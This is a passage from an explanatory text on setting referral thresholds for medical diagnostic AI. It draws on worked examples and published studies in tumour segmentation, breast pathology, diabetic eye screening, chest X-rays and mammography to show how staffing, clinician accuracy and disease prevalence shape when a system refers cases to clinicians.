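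Their best uncertainty score was the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the tumour's volume across the networks' outlines divided by the average volume. With five networks, the line gave a threshold of 0.20. If the five volumes are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 cm³, the score is 0.14 and the system keeps the outline. If they are 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 cm³, the score is 0.28 and the system refers the scan to a clinician. Five outlines of equal volume would score zero even if they were in different places.

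When an uncertainty threshold is derived from a minimum Dice score, the result depends on which variable the fitted line predicts. Suppose Dice scores average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.14, uncertainty averages 0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.12, and the correlation between them is −0.7. For a minimum Dice score of 0.61, a line that predicts uncertainty from Dice gives a threshold of 0.20, while a line that predicts Dice from uncertainty gives 0.29. Clinic staff need the second line because they know the uncertainty and want to predict the quality. With a threshold of 0.20, patients at the threshold have an average Dice score of 0.68, so the system refers more patients than the 0.61 criterion requires.

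Sahlsten and colleagues then tested the threshold on 67 patients from another hospital. They report that it sorted 86.6% of them correctly, keeping good outlines and referring poor ones. Only one set of counts fits the published percentages, and the table gives those counts for two uncertainty scores.

| Rule | Patients referred | Poor outlines referred | Poor outlines kept | Sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
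| Coefficient of variation | 5 | 4 | 8 | 87% |
| Average entropy inside the outline | 29 | 9 | 3 | 66% |
| Refer nobody | 0 | 0 | 12 | 82% |

Referring nobody would have sorted 82% of the outlines correctly, so 87% is a small gain, and the system did not refer eight of the 12 poor outlines. The entropy score sorted a much smaller share correctly, but it missed only three poor outlines. It caught five more than the system did, with 24 more referrals, or about five for each extra poor outline caught, which a radiotherapy team might accept. The share sorted correctly treats a needless check and a missed poor outline as equally bad. A lower threshold on the coefficient of variation might be better still, because that score followed the true Dice score more closely (an absolute correlation of 0.72, against 0.47 for entropy).

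The team also tried thresholds aimed at higher Dice scores. Those for 0.80 referred at most one of the 67 patients and left the average Dice score at 0.72 or 0.73. That is fewer referrals than the 0.61 target produced, although a stricter target should produce more, so the team must have calculated these thresholds differently. With dropout left on and the coefficient of variation as the score, the threshold for 0.85 referred 20 patients, and the other 47 averaged 0.77. The threshold for 0.90 left only two patients unreferred. None of the thresholds produced its target average Dice score.

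Sahlsten, Jaskari and colleagues (2023) argue in *Application of simultaneous uncertainty quantification for image segmentation with probabilistic deep learning*, an earlier version of the study, that fixed values like these suit a clinic better than percentiles. A percentile needs a batch of patients to rank, but patients arrive one at a time. The earlier version reports median Dice scores, which were higher than the averages (0.78 against 0.72 with dropout left on), so a standard for outlines should specify whether the average or the median score has to meet it.

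The argument for 0.61 is that a clinician's outline would match a colleague's only about that well, so referral may not improve an outline at that level. But the same reasoning lowers the required score as clinicians disagree more. If their average agreement were 0.45, the system could keep outlines scoring 0.45, although wide disagreement is also a good reason to get a second opinion. Clinicians probably agree less than average on the difficult tumours in the referral queue. Only one clinician had outlined each test scan, so a second might have accepted some of the 12 "poor" outlines.

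A team can also use clinicians' doubts to check a threshold it has chosen some other way. Leibig and colleagues treated disease status as undefined for patients with one eye labelled healthy and the other diseased. With τ at 0.2, nearly 20% of the referred images came from such patients, compared with about 8% of the retained ones. In the English screening programme these patients would not be ambiguous, because the worse eye determines what happens next.

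### A threshold for each action

With a single τ, a team treats every automatic decision as equally risky, but in breast pathology the consequences of a mistake depend on the kind of decision. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests BRAVE, a model that reads digitised slides of breast tissue, with two thresholds. The rule-out threshold is for clearing a case without routine review, and the rule-in threshold is for moving a case to the front of the queue. Pathologists read everything in between as usual.

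The team set the rule-out threshold so that BRAVE cleared no positive case in their own past data, which means a negative predictive value (NPV) of 100%. For rule-in, they required a precision of 100% for cancer in biopsies and 90% for HER2, a protein that helps determine treatment. They then locked the thresholds and ran BRAVE on new cases at three hospitals without changing anyone's care.

| Task | Action | Required on past cases | Result on new cases |
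|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in biopsies | Rule out | NPV 100% | NPV 95.3%, clearing 76.9% of negatives |
| Cancer in biopsies | Rule in | Precision 100% | Precision 100%, on a small group |
| HER2 in biopsies | Rule out | NPV 100% | NPV 95.7%, clearing 20.5% of negatives |
| HER2 in biopsies | Rule in | Precision 90% | Precision 100%, prioritising 6.3% |
| Cancer in samples frozen during surgery | Rule out | NPV 100% | NPV 97.3%, clearing 70.1% of negatives |
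| Tumour subtype after surgery | Rule out | NPV 100% | NPV 100%, triaging 78.8% |

An NPV of 95.3% means that 47 of every 1,000 biopsies BRAVE cleared contained cancer. This is far from Xu and colleagues' own requirement, though they describe the cleared cases as safely excluded. They had set the threshold for frozen samples on 101 past cases. BRAVE cleared 68 of these, too few to establish an NPV close to 100%.

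The 90% requirement for HER2 shows why each threshold should be set for a specific action. If a rule-in result only moves a patient up the queue, one wrong result in ten does little harm, because a pathologist still reads the slide. Xu and colleagues suggest that confident positives could also reduce the need for confirmatory genetic tests. That error rate would then be much more serious, because some patients could receive a drug that doesn't suit their tumour.

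The rule-out approach's coverage also varied widely between tasks. On slides from other hospitals, BRAVE cleared 68.5% of cases when looking for cancer in lymph nodes but only 8.8% when checking surgical margins, the edges of the removed tissue. Surgeons use the margin result to decide whether to remove more tissue during the same operation, and Xu and colleagues consider a conservative threshold reasonable for this task. However, the low coverage largely reflects how hard it is to find tiny remnants of tumour, rather than a judgement about how much worse it is to miss tumour at the margin.

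A looser threshold is reasonable for a second look at biopsies that pathologists had called negative, because a false alarm leads only to another reading. For the oestrogen receptor, which also guides treatment, the team wanted to find at least 40% of the missed positives while re-reading at most 40% of the cases. With the threshold they chose, 74 re-readings found 22 missed positives. On new cases, pathologists needed eight re-readings per missed positive for the oestrogen receptor, 2.5 for the progesterone receptor and 2.2 for Ki67, a marker of cell division.

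### What automated eye screening has to achieve

In England, trained staff grade every screening photograph, and the 85% and 80% minimums apply to these graders. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues explain in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* that the specificity minimum exists to limit needless hospital referrals.

The UK National Screening Committee's evidence review *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026) concludes that some automated systems are accurate enough to try in the NHS, but that there is too little evidence about their effects on patients and costs. The review compares the systems with human graders instead of setting a fixed minimum. The committee opened a consultation on the review until 3 August 2026 and confirmed that it did not yet recommend automated grading (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial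 intelligence*, 2026). Scotland has used an automated grader since 2011.

Under the English proposal, the system would replace the first human grader. Human graders would still see every image that the system classifies as positive or ungradable, plus a random 10% of the negatives. Rudnicka and colleagues tested eight commercial systems in this role on about 200,000 screenings from North East London. The table gives specificity as 100% minus the false positive rate they report.

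| System | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sensitivity if ungradable counts as positive | Screenings sent to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 30.5% | 95.9% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 60.2% | 97.8% | 48.5% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 39.9% | 92.3% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 74.5% | 83.5% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 56.0% | 83.0% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 80.9% | 80.3% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 86.5% | 75.2% | 22.8% |
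| Retmarker | 83.7% | 75.4% | 78.5% | 32.7% |

Only Remidio meets both parts of the human standard, and no system reaches the older standard's 95% specificity. However, the evidence review rates Remidio as less sensitive than human graders. The three systems it rates as comparable to humans on sensitivity, NEC, EyeArt and EyeCheckup, all fall far below the specificity minimum.

Some specificity figures are low because the systems detect any retinopathy, while the standard counts only disease that needs referral. About three quarters of MONA's false alarms were in patients with mild retinopathy.

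In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised its first system that makes the decision alone, IDx-DR, after a trial in primary care clinics led by the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff. The trial's endpoints were sensitivity above 85% and specificity above 82.5% for more than mild retinopathy, and IDx-DR reached 87.2% and 90.7%. These figures exclude the 3.9% of participants for whom it gave no result. A specificity minimum makes more sense in this role, because no human checks a positive result before the patient goes to an eye specialist.

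### Ungradable images

Human graders classed about 5,600 of the London screenings (2.8%) as ungradable. If those count as positive, no system passes both parts of the human standard. Based on the reported figures, EyeArt flagged about 96% of the ungradable screenings and MONA about 36%, so MONA called nearly two thirds of them free of disease.

A system needs a check on image quality as well as an uncertainty threshold. When Leibig and colleagues gave their networks about 49,000 everyday photographs, the uncertainty scores overlapped heavily with those for retinal images from the main test set. A more experienced grader can help with an uncertain image, but if a cataract blocks the view, the patient needs an examination with a slit lamp, a microscope for looking into the eye. The English programme already sends patients with ungradable images for one.

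### Gaps in the standards

A minimum sensitivity can apply to the cases the system keeps or to the whole programme. In the cohort of 1,000 patients, the system had 96% sensitivity and 96% specificity on the 800 it kept, enough to pass both British standards. If clinicians then found only 18 of the 30 diseased patients in the referral queue, the programme's sensitivity would be 85%, the same as the model's alone, and would not meet the NHS requirement of more than 85%.

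In the English proposal, the system keeps only the cases it reads as negative, so it misses every diseased patient among them, and its sensitivity on those cases is zero by definition. The useful figures are the NPV of the retained cases and the sensitivity of the whole programme. All eight systems had an NPV above 96%, so a 95% minimum would not distinguish between them. MONA's sensitivity of 84.2% fails the human standard, but if graders found every diseased patient in the random 10% of negatives, the programme's sensitivity would be about 85.8%, which passes. Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues (2025), in *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening*, set out the committee's approach and argue for judging the whole screening pathway. They warn that graders may change their own readings when they know the system's answer, so calculations like the one for MONA need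 testing in practice.

A single sensitivity figure also gives every missed case the same weight, whatever its severity. Of the 24,479 screenings that needed referral in the London data, 1,978 showed proliferative retinopathy, the most dangerous stage. A system that missed all of those and nothing else would have 92% sensitivity and pass the English standard, which has no separate minimum for this group. The real systems found 95.8–99.5% of them. Meeting an overall minimum also doesn't guarantee the same sensitivity in every age group. Remidio's sensitivity was 87.0% overall but 82.2% among people aged 75 and over.

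None of these requirements sets a limit on uncertainty. A gradable image that the system only just classes as healthy counts as an ordinary negative, and nine in ten negatives never reach a human. A programme could use τ to choose extra negatives for checking. MONA's negatives included about 3,900 patients who needed referral, and a random 10% would contain about 390 of them. If the most uncertain 10% contained half of the 3,900, graders could find about five times as many for the same work. The programme should still check some negatives at random, because a sample chosen by uncertainty can't show how many confident mistakes the system makes.

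### Discretion where guidelines are silent, old or in conflict

The eye-screening results are a good reason to apply standards with discretion. A manager who applied the human standard literally would choose Remidio, which finds 87% of the patients who need referral, over EyeArt, which finds 98%. Macdonald and colleagues argue that high specificity matters less when human graders can overturn false alarms, and they describe the choice of operating point as a clinical decision. Clinicians can therefore reasonably relax the specificity minimum for a first reader and demand more sensitivity. Humans would then have more screenings to read, since EyeArt sends them 48.5% of screenings and Remidio sends 28.3%.

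Standards also change. NHS England updated its pathway standards for the programme in October 2024, but The Ophthalmologist's *Keeping an Eye on Diabetes* reported that NHS England would set definitive performance thresholds only once it had enough data, which it expected by the third quarter of 2026. A hospital that sets τ to match a published figure should record the figure's date and the role it was for, so that staff know when to revisit the choice.

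Where no guideline exists, the team has to supply the judgement, as Xu and colleagues did with their 40% limits for second looks. The danger is that a team, or a company with a product to sell, sees the results first and then picks a standard that the system passes. Six of the eight retinal systems came with a second operating threshold, which makes this easier. A hospital can guard against it by settling four things before anyone sees the test results:

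- what counts as disease;
- how to count ungradable images;
- whether the minimum applies to the system or the whole programme;
- the minimum itself.

Clinicians can also add rules that don't depend on the model's output. English graders have to look more closely at patients whose vision is 6/12 (reading at 6 metres what a person with normal sight reads at 12) or worse. When Rudnicka and colleagues treated every such patient as positive, all eight systems had a sensitivity of at least 87%, whereas two had been below 85% without this rule. Among the eight systems, the lowest share of screenings sent to humans rose from 23% to 35%.

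## How do staffing and clinicians' own accuracy limit the choice?

Every stricter standard or extra rule sends more patients to clinicians, whose hours are limited. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 images a day, the system refers 15% of them, and a clinician needs three minutes to review each referral. Review then takes 150 × 3 = 450 minutes, or 7.5 hours, which is one person's working day. If the hospital can spare only five hours, clinicians can review 100 images, so staff have to raise the referral threshold τ until the system refers 10%.

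Three minutes per image may be too low an estimate, because referred images tend to be the difficult ones. At five minutes each, 150 images take 12.5 hours. The number of referrals also varies by chance. Even if every image had the same 15% chance of referral, the daily count would fall between about 128 and 172 on most days, a difference of more than two hours of reading. If the referral rate rises to 20% and staffing stays the same, 50 images a day go unread, and after four working weeks 1,000 patients are waiting.

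Staff can avoid a backlog by letting τ vary so that the system refers the 150 cases with the highest expected cost each day. Franc and colleagues proved that this policy is best for a fixed coverage. But on a day with many difficult images, the system keeps some that it would have referred on an easier day. A screening programme can hold a busy day's referrals until a quieter one, but an emergency department can't delay the review of a head scan that way.

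### A recall target can use up the whole saving

*SpatialUQ* (Mahbub, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) simulated referral on 25,596 chest X-rays, each of which could show any of 14 findings. Its uncertainty score rises as a model's prediction for the whole X-ray differs more from the model's average prediction for five parts of it (the four quarters and the centre).

The threshold for a model called EfficientNet-B4 was set on validation images so that the system would miss no more than 5% of the diseased ones. The model then referred 97.7% of the test images. In the hospital with 1,000 images a day, clinicians would read 977 of them and save 69 minutes of the 50 hours needed to read them all. A second model, ViT-B/16, referred 96.4% under the same rule.

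EfficientNet-B4's false negative rate was 0.93%, below the 5% target, so the threshold was stricter than it needed to be. Loosening it would not have helped much, though. The system kept 2.3% of the images, and if misses rose in proportion, it could have kept only about 12% before its false negative rate reached 5%.

The saving is so small because an uncertainty score measures the model's doubt about its prediction, which can be low for an X-ray with obvious pneumonia and high for a healthy one with an unusual feature. A threshold on this score therefore has to refer nearly all images to clinicians to include nearly all the diseased ones. A hospital that wants to clear healthy patients safely would do better with a cut-off on the predicted probability of disease, like the rule-out threshold in breast pathology.

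Mahbub and colleagues consider it more useful to refer a fixed number of the highest-scoring images. With a third model, DenseNet-121, referring the top 9.2% of images caught 20% of the model's failures, and 54.5% of the referred images were failures. Referring 14.6%, close to the 15% in the hospital example, caught 30%. At that rate, clinicians would spend more than seven hours a day reviewing images, and 70% of the failures would still not be referred.

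A "failure" here is any image whose Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth, is in the worst quarter. A quarter of images are therefore failures however accurate the model is, and a correct diagnosis can count as one. Referring 9.2% of images lowers the share of failures among the rest only from 25% to 22%.

The score also worked badly for small findings. For lung nodules, it ranked DenseNet-121's failures worse than chance, so a clinic using the score to look for early lung cancer would spend its reading time on the wrong X-rays.

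### Recall over all patients

In the cohort of 1,000 patients, the system kept 70 of the 100 people with the disease and found 67 of them. It referred the other 30 to clinicians, so total recall also depends on how many of those the clinicians find.

| Clinicians' recall on referred patients | Found by clinicians | Found by the system | Total recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 67 | 97% |
| 90% | 27 | 67 | 94% |
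| 60% | 18 | 67 | 85% |
| 50% | 15 | 67 | 82% |

The model working alone found 18 of those 30 patients, so referral raises recall above the original 85% only if clinicians find more than 60% of them. Even perfect clinicians can't raise recall above 97%, because the system has cleared three people who have the disease. If a programme requires 95% recall, clinicians must find at least 28 of the 30.

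Recall on retained cases is 96% in all four rows, so a hospital that looks only at that figure can't distinguish an arrangement that finds nine more patients than the model alone from one that finds three fewer.

Referral can still be worthwhile when clinicians find no more disease than the model, because they may raise fewer false alarms. The model raised 60 false alarms among the 170 healthy patients in the referral queue. If clinicians raise 17 among the same patients, total false alarms fall from 90 to 47 and precision rises from 49% to 64%, while total recall stays at 85%.

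### More referrals can mean more errors

Cases that are hard for the model are often hard for doctors too. Konuk and colleagues compared an AI with 66 doctors on ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients, with about 14 doctors' readings per exam. Doctors made more errors on cases where the AI was less certain, but their error rate rose more slowly than the AI's. The AI made fewer errors than the doctors when its certainty was high, but more when it fell below a certain level.

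Konuk and colleagues find the best referral rate by adding the AI's errors on the cases it keeps to the doctors' errors on the cases it refers, then dividing by the total number of patients. The table applies this method to the 1,000-patient cohort. Its hypothetical clinicians misread 25 of the 100 most uncertain patients, 18 of the next 100, 13 of the third 100 and 10 of the fourth, and take three minutes to read each patient.

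| Patients referred | Model's errors | Clinicians' errors | Total errors | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | 0 | 105 | 0 hours |
| 100 | 60 | 25 | 85 | 5 hours |
| 200 | 33 | 43 | 76 | 10 hours |
| 300 | 21 | 56 | 77 | 15 hours |
| 400 | 13 | 66 | 79 | 20 hours |
| 1,000 | 0 | 103 | 103 | 50 hours |

The first five hours of reading prevent 20 errors and the next five prevent nine, but the five after that add one error. If the hospital has only five hours, staffing determines τ and the system refers 100 patients. With 20 hours available, the clinicians' accuracy determines τ, so the system should refer about 200 patients and the other ten hours are better used elsewhere. A hospital that considers a miss worse than a false alarm would weight the errors before adding them, which could raise or lower the best τ.

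In Konuk and colleagues' data, doctors and AI together did better than either alone. On images from types of ultrasound machine not used in the AI's training, the combined F1 score was about 4% higher than either's, and doctors read 75% fewer cases. The best share of cases for the AI to handle without referral varied widely between methods. On familiar images, it was 95% with a method that corrects the model's probabilities and 60% with one that trains several networks together, so a hospital can't copy the best referral rate from a system that computes uncertainty differently.

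Konuk and colleagues apparently chose both the best uncertainty score and the best referral rate on the test patients, and the main experiment had only 278 of them. The gains are therefore probably somewhat smaller in new patients.

### Assuming a dermatologist's accuracy

Many teams have no clinicians' readings for their test images, so they assume how accurate clinicians would be. Mobiny, Singh and Nguyen (2019), in *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, did this for a network that sorts skin images into seven kinds of lesion. They ran each image through the network ten times with dropout on, used the entropy of the average prediction as the uncertainty score, and assumed that dermatologists would be right on 60% to 80% of the referred images. The range came from earlier studies, in which beginners did much worse than dermatologists with at least five years'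 experience.

The network alone was right on 83.6% of images. The table combines the network's reported accuracy on the retained images with the two assumed accuracies for dermatologists.

| Images referred | Network's accuracy on the rest | Team accuracy, dermatologist at 60% | Team accuracy, dermatologist at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| 25% | 90% | 82.5% | 87.5% |
| 40% | 95% | 81% | 89% |
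| 100% | – | 60% | 80% |

With the less accurate dermatologist, the team does worse than the network alone at every referral rate, although the network's accuracy on the images it retains climbs to 95%. With the more accurate one, the team does best when the system refers about 35% of images, and Mobiny and colleagues report an accuracy of almost 90% at that rate. These figures imply that the network was right on roughly 64% of the images it would refer, so referral helps only if the dermatologist does better than that on the same images.

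Dermatologists are probably less accurate on difficult images than on easy ones. If a dermatologist who is right 80% of the time overall is right on only 70% of the referred images, team accuracy at a 35% referral rate is about 86%, instead of the almost 90% expected with equal accuracy on all images. The gain over the network alone shrinks from nearly six percentage points to about two, while the dermatologist's workload stays the same.

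Referral also did little to improve the diagnosis of melanoma, the most dangerous lesion in the set. The network was not significantly more uncertain about the melanomas it got wrong than about those it got right, so referring more cases would mostly improve the diagnosis of other lesions.

### Learning where clinicians do better

CoDoC, a system from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, uses clinicians' past readings to decide which cases to refer. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes it as an addition to an existing diagnostic model, which it leaves unchanged. For each past case, it needs the model's score, the clinician's reading and the true outcome, but not the images. According to Google DeepMind's *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, a few hundred past cases are typically enough.

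CoDoC picks the scores to refer so as to maximise

λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the hospital chooses. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the past data hold 100 cancers and 9,900 healthy women. The model calls every score between 0.2 and 0.3 negative, and that band holds 10 of the cancers and 990 of the healthy women. If radiologists recalled six of the ten women with cancer and 50 of the healthy ones, referring the band raises sensitivity by six percentage points and lowers specificity by half a point, so CoDoC refers it. If radiologists had found none of the ten, referral would only add false alarms, and CoDoC would leave the band to the model.

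An uncertainty threshold ignores this difference, because it refers cases where the model is uncertain, whether or not clinicians find them easier. In this example, the seemingly neutral setting of λ = 0.5 weights one missed cancer the same as 99 false alarms, because there are 99 healthy women for every woman with cancer.

Dvijotham and colleagues also explain why a simple search for the best cut-offs can go wrong. With few positive cases, many pairs of cut-offs give exactly the same result on past data, so the search cannot choose between them. CoDoC smooths the distributions of scores before comparing the clinicians with the model, which gives one set of cut-offs. The UK data they used to fit it had only 243 cancers among 12,169 cases.

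The test of CoDoC used mammograms from 25,856 women in England and the radiologists' original readings. In England, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third may arbitrate.

| Who decides | Human readings per woman | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First radiologist alone | 1 | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| CoDoC with first radiologist, favouring specificity | 0.15 | 64.4% | 96.5% |
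| CoDoC with first radiologist, favouring sensitivity | 0.34 | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| Double reading | about 2 | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, favouring specificity | 1.4 fewer than double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The first CoDoC row uses 150 readings per 1,000 women, the same referral rate as in the hospital example. At that rate, 44 women per 1,000 were called back for more tests, compared with 70 for the AI alone, with practically the same sensitivity. The row below it uses 190 more readings per 1,000 women, which raises sensitivity by about eight points but lowers specificity by nearly five.

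Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC with double reading produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading alone. But the specificities in the table imply a fall of about a fifth, or roughly 200 fewer false positives among the 25,856 women.

Other tests show the limits of this approach. In one American dataset, CoDoC matched radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, but the test set apparently contained only about 30 cancers. For tuberculosis, it cut false positives by 5–15% with three of five commercial products. With the other two, no rule based on the product's score could have significantly improved results. Referral can't help much if the AI and the clinicians do about equally well at every score.

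### Networks that learn to defer

Some researchers build referral into the diagnostic model itself, a method called learned deferral. The network has three possible outputs, "diseased", "healthy" and "defer", and training penalises it for each deferral as well as each error.

Wundram and Baumgartner compared two such methods against uncertainty thresholds on the glaucoma photographs. As the learned methods deferred more images, balanced accuracy on the rest rose at first, but it began to fall once one method had deferred about 15% of images and the other about 40%. One of the two had learned to defer mainly photographs that showed glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Accuracy kept rising with most of the uncertainty scores.

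For a hospital with changing staff levels, uncertainty thresholds and learned deferral differ more in practicality than in accuracy. Staff can change the referral rate of an uncertainty threshold by changing one number, while learned deferral requires engineers to retrain the network with a different penalty. Wundram and Baumgartner trained ten versions of each method, and small changes in the penalty often changed the deferral rate greatly. They could hardly produce any versions with high deferral rates.

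*Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2021) proposed one of the two learned methods in that comparison and had found it more effective. The method trains 50 networks, then a further small network that uses all 50 predictions, and how much they differ, to diagnose or defer. For fluid around the lungs, it deferred 36% of patients, while a learned method without uncertainty information deferred 69% at the same F1 score of 0.96. On heart attack records, however, it deferred only slightly fewer patients than a plain uncertainty threshold (49% instead of 51%).

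The plain threshold failed on another of Liu and colleagues' tasks, predicting from hospital records whether a patient had any other serious illness. All 50 networks gave the same answer for 86% of patients, so those patients had an uncertainty score of zero. The threshold could refer at most the other 14%, even if clinicians had time for more. Liu and colleagues' method deferred 49% and raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.82, while the threshold raised it only to 0.73. A team can avoid such ties by using a finer score, such as the average predicted probability.

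Liu and colleagues balanced their data so that about half the patients had each condition, whereas only 3% of the glaucoma photographs showed the disease. This difference may partly explain why the method did worse on the glaucoma photographs.

Neither paper included real clinicians. Wundram and Baumgartner scored only the photographs the system kept, and the overall score Liu and colleagues report assumes that every deferred patient gets the right diagnosis. Under that assumption, referring more patients can never lower the score, so a hospital can't use it to find the point where more referrals start to do harm.

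### How clinicians respond to "the model defers to you"

The CoDoC results depend on readings that radiologists made years earlier, without knowing that an AI had referred the case to them. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested whether clinicians behave the same way when they do know. They recruited 259 clinicians from nine US states who care for hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe shortness of breath. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease called COPD. A patient can have several of these at once, and each needs its own treatment.

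Every clinician treated three written cases without AI and then six with it. The AI gave a score for each condition that might be the cause. It showed 125 clinicians all its scores, including wrong ones. For the other 134, it withheld the wrong scores, along with a few right ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you". These clinicians first had to confirm that a withheld score was not evidence for or against the condition. For both groups, the table covers only the conditions whose scores were withheld from the second group.

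| Measure | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians did not give | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

When the AI deferred instead of showing wrong scores, clinicians no longer gave extra unnecessary treatments, but they still missed extra needed ones, as many as when they saw the wrong scores. Missed treatments are probably the worse error in this disease, because delaying antibiotics can be more dangerous than giving them unnecessarily.

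Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the explanation, or paid more attention to the conditions that showed a score. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly more difficult when the AI deferred. The rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by two points among those who had. The study was too small to test that difference, and the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians.

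The size of the effect is uncertain. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of it. The AI also withheld some scores while showing others for the same patient, unlike a system that refers the whole case. The study used written cases in an online survey, without the pressure of a ward.

If the effect carries over, it would lower the whole system's recall. Suppose clinicians in the 1,000-patient cohort would normally find 27 of the 30 referred patients who have the disease. If the referral message raised their miss rate by the same 11 points, from 10% to 21%, they would find about 24, and total recall would fall from 94% to 91%. Retraining the model or moving τ slightly wouldn't recover those three patients, but training the clinicians might. A hospital can check for the effect by measuring its clinicians' accuracy on cases that the live system has referred, instead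 of relying on their old readings.

### Breast screening in practice

Breast screening has the most evidence from real programmes, partly because reading every mammogram twice takes so much of radiologists' time. These programmes mostly set cut-offs on a cancer score, but they also have to decide how much work to automate. In most of them the AI only reduces the number of human readings. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a Swedish trial in which low-risk mammograms went to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and only a score of 10 led to a second reading, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

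A 2026 trial by Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues went further by excluding low-risk mammograms from human reading altogether, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. The table takes the trial's results from the abstract published by France's Institut national du cancer, and the other programmes' results from the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

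| Programme | Role of the AI | Radiologists' workload | Cancers found per 1,000 women, without and with AI | Recalls or false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elías-Cabot and colleagues | Clears low-risk mammograms alone | −63.6% | 6.3 and 7.3 | Recalls up 14.8% |
| Swedish trial | Sends about 90% to a single radiologist | −44.3% | 5.1 and 6.1 | False positives 1.5% in both groups |
| Danish programme | Assists double reading | −33.5% | 7.0 and 8.2 | False positives down from 2.39% to 1.63% |
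| German programme | Assists radiologists | Not given | 5.7 and 6.7 | Recalls 38.3 and 37.4 per 1,000 |

All four found at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, including the programmes in which humans still read every mammogram. So the gain probably comes mainly from the AI flagging suspicious mammograms rather than from letting humans skip the others. The German figures come from routine use, not a randomised trial. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* counted an examination in the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists had used the system, so the groups may have differed in ways other than AI use.

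Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that radiologists read only about a third of the examinations in the trial by Elías-Cabot and colleagues. The recall rate failed the trial's test of being no worse than before. Recalls also take staff time, which the reading workload figure leaves out. For example, if a programme's recalls rose from 40 to 46 per 1,000 women, and each reading took a minute and each recall an hour, cutting 2,000 readings by 63.6% would save about 21 hours, but the extra recalls would use six of them.

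The results also depended on the type of scan. On ordinary digital mammograms, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image from X-rays at several angles, detection and recall stayed about the same, while the workload fell by 65.5%.

Screening with AI can find more cancers overall and still miss some in the mammograms that nobody read. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* counted the cancers that an AI system would have missed this way in Norwegian data from 2004 to 2021. Two radiologists had read each mammogram, so the outcome was known for every examination that the AI would have cleared.

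The 70% of examinations with the lowest scores contained 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found, or 1.8%. In 12 of those 107 cases, both radiologists had rated the mammogram more than mildly suspicious. The same 70% also contained 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next. Radiologists had not detected those 625 at screening, so clearing the examinations would not have caused them to be missed. The other 1,187 were in the 30% that radiologists would still read, and they might find some of them with more time per mammogram.

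Clearing the 70% would have saved about 1.4 million readings and missed 107 cancers, or one cancer for every 13,300 readings. At one minute per reading, that is about 220 hours of a radiologist's time per missed cancer. This average is too favourable for choosing the cut-off, because the last few percent of examinations below it probably contain cancer more often than the rest. A programme deciding between 60% and 70% should compare the cancers in the examinations between those two cut-offs with the readings that clearing them would save.

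## Does a threshold chosen in one place hold in another?

The Norwegian screening figures come from one country's women and mammography machines, so a programme elsewhere that copied the threshold could miss more cancers or save less work. A threshold can fail in a new place because the disease is rarer or more common there, the equipment or patients differ, staff apply it to another disease, or the model behaves differently in some groups of patients.

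### When the disease is rarer or more common

Suppose a system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. At a clinic where 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, it finds 90 of them and raises 90 false alarms, so its precision is 50%. At a clinic where only 10 of 1,000 are ill, it finds nine and raises 99 false alarms, so its precision is about 8%, even though its sensitivity and specificity are the same.

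The referral limits move for the same reason. If a model learned from patients of whom 10% were ill, that 10% is built into its probabilities. At a hospital where 1% are ill, every patient's odds of disease, p/(1 − p), are 11 times lower than the model's probabilities imply, provided that ill patients' images look the same in both places and healthy patients' images do too. If the rate instead rises from 1% to 10%, the odds are 11 times higher.

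| Model's probability | True probability, moving from 10% ill to 1% | True probability, moving from 1% ill to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 37% |
| 0.50 | 8% | 92% |
| 0.85 | 34% | 98% |

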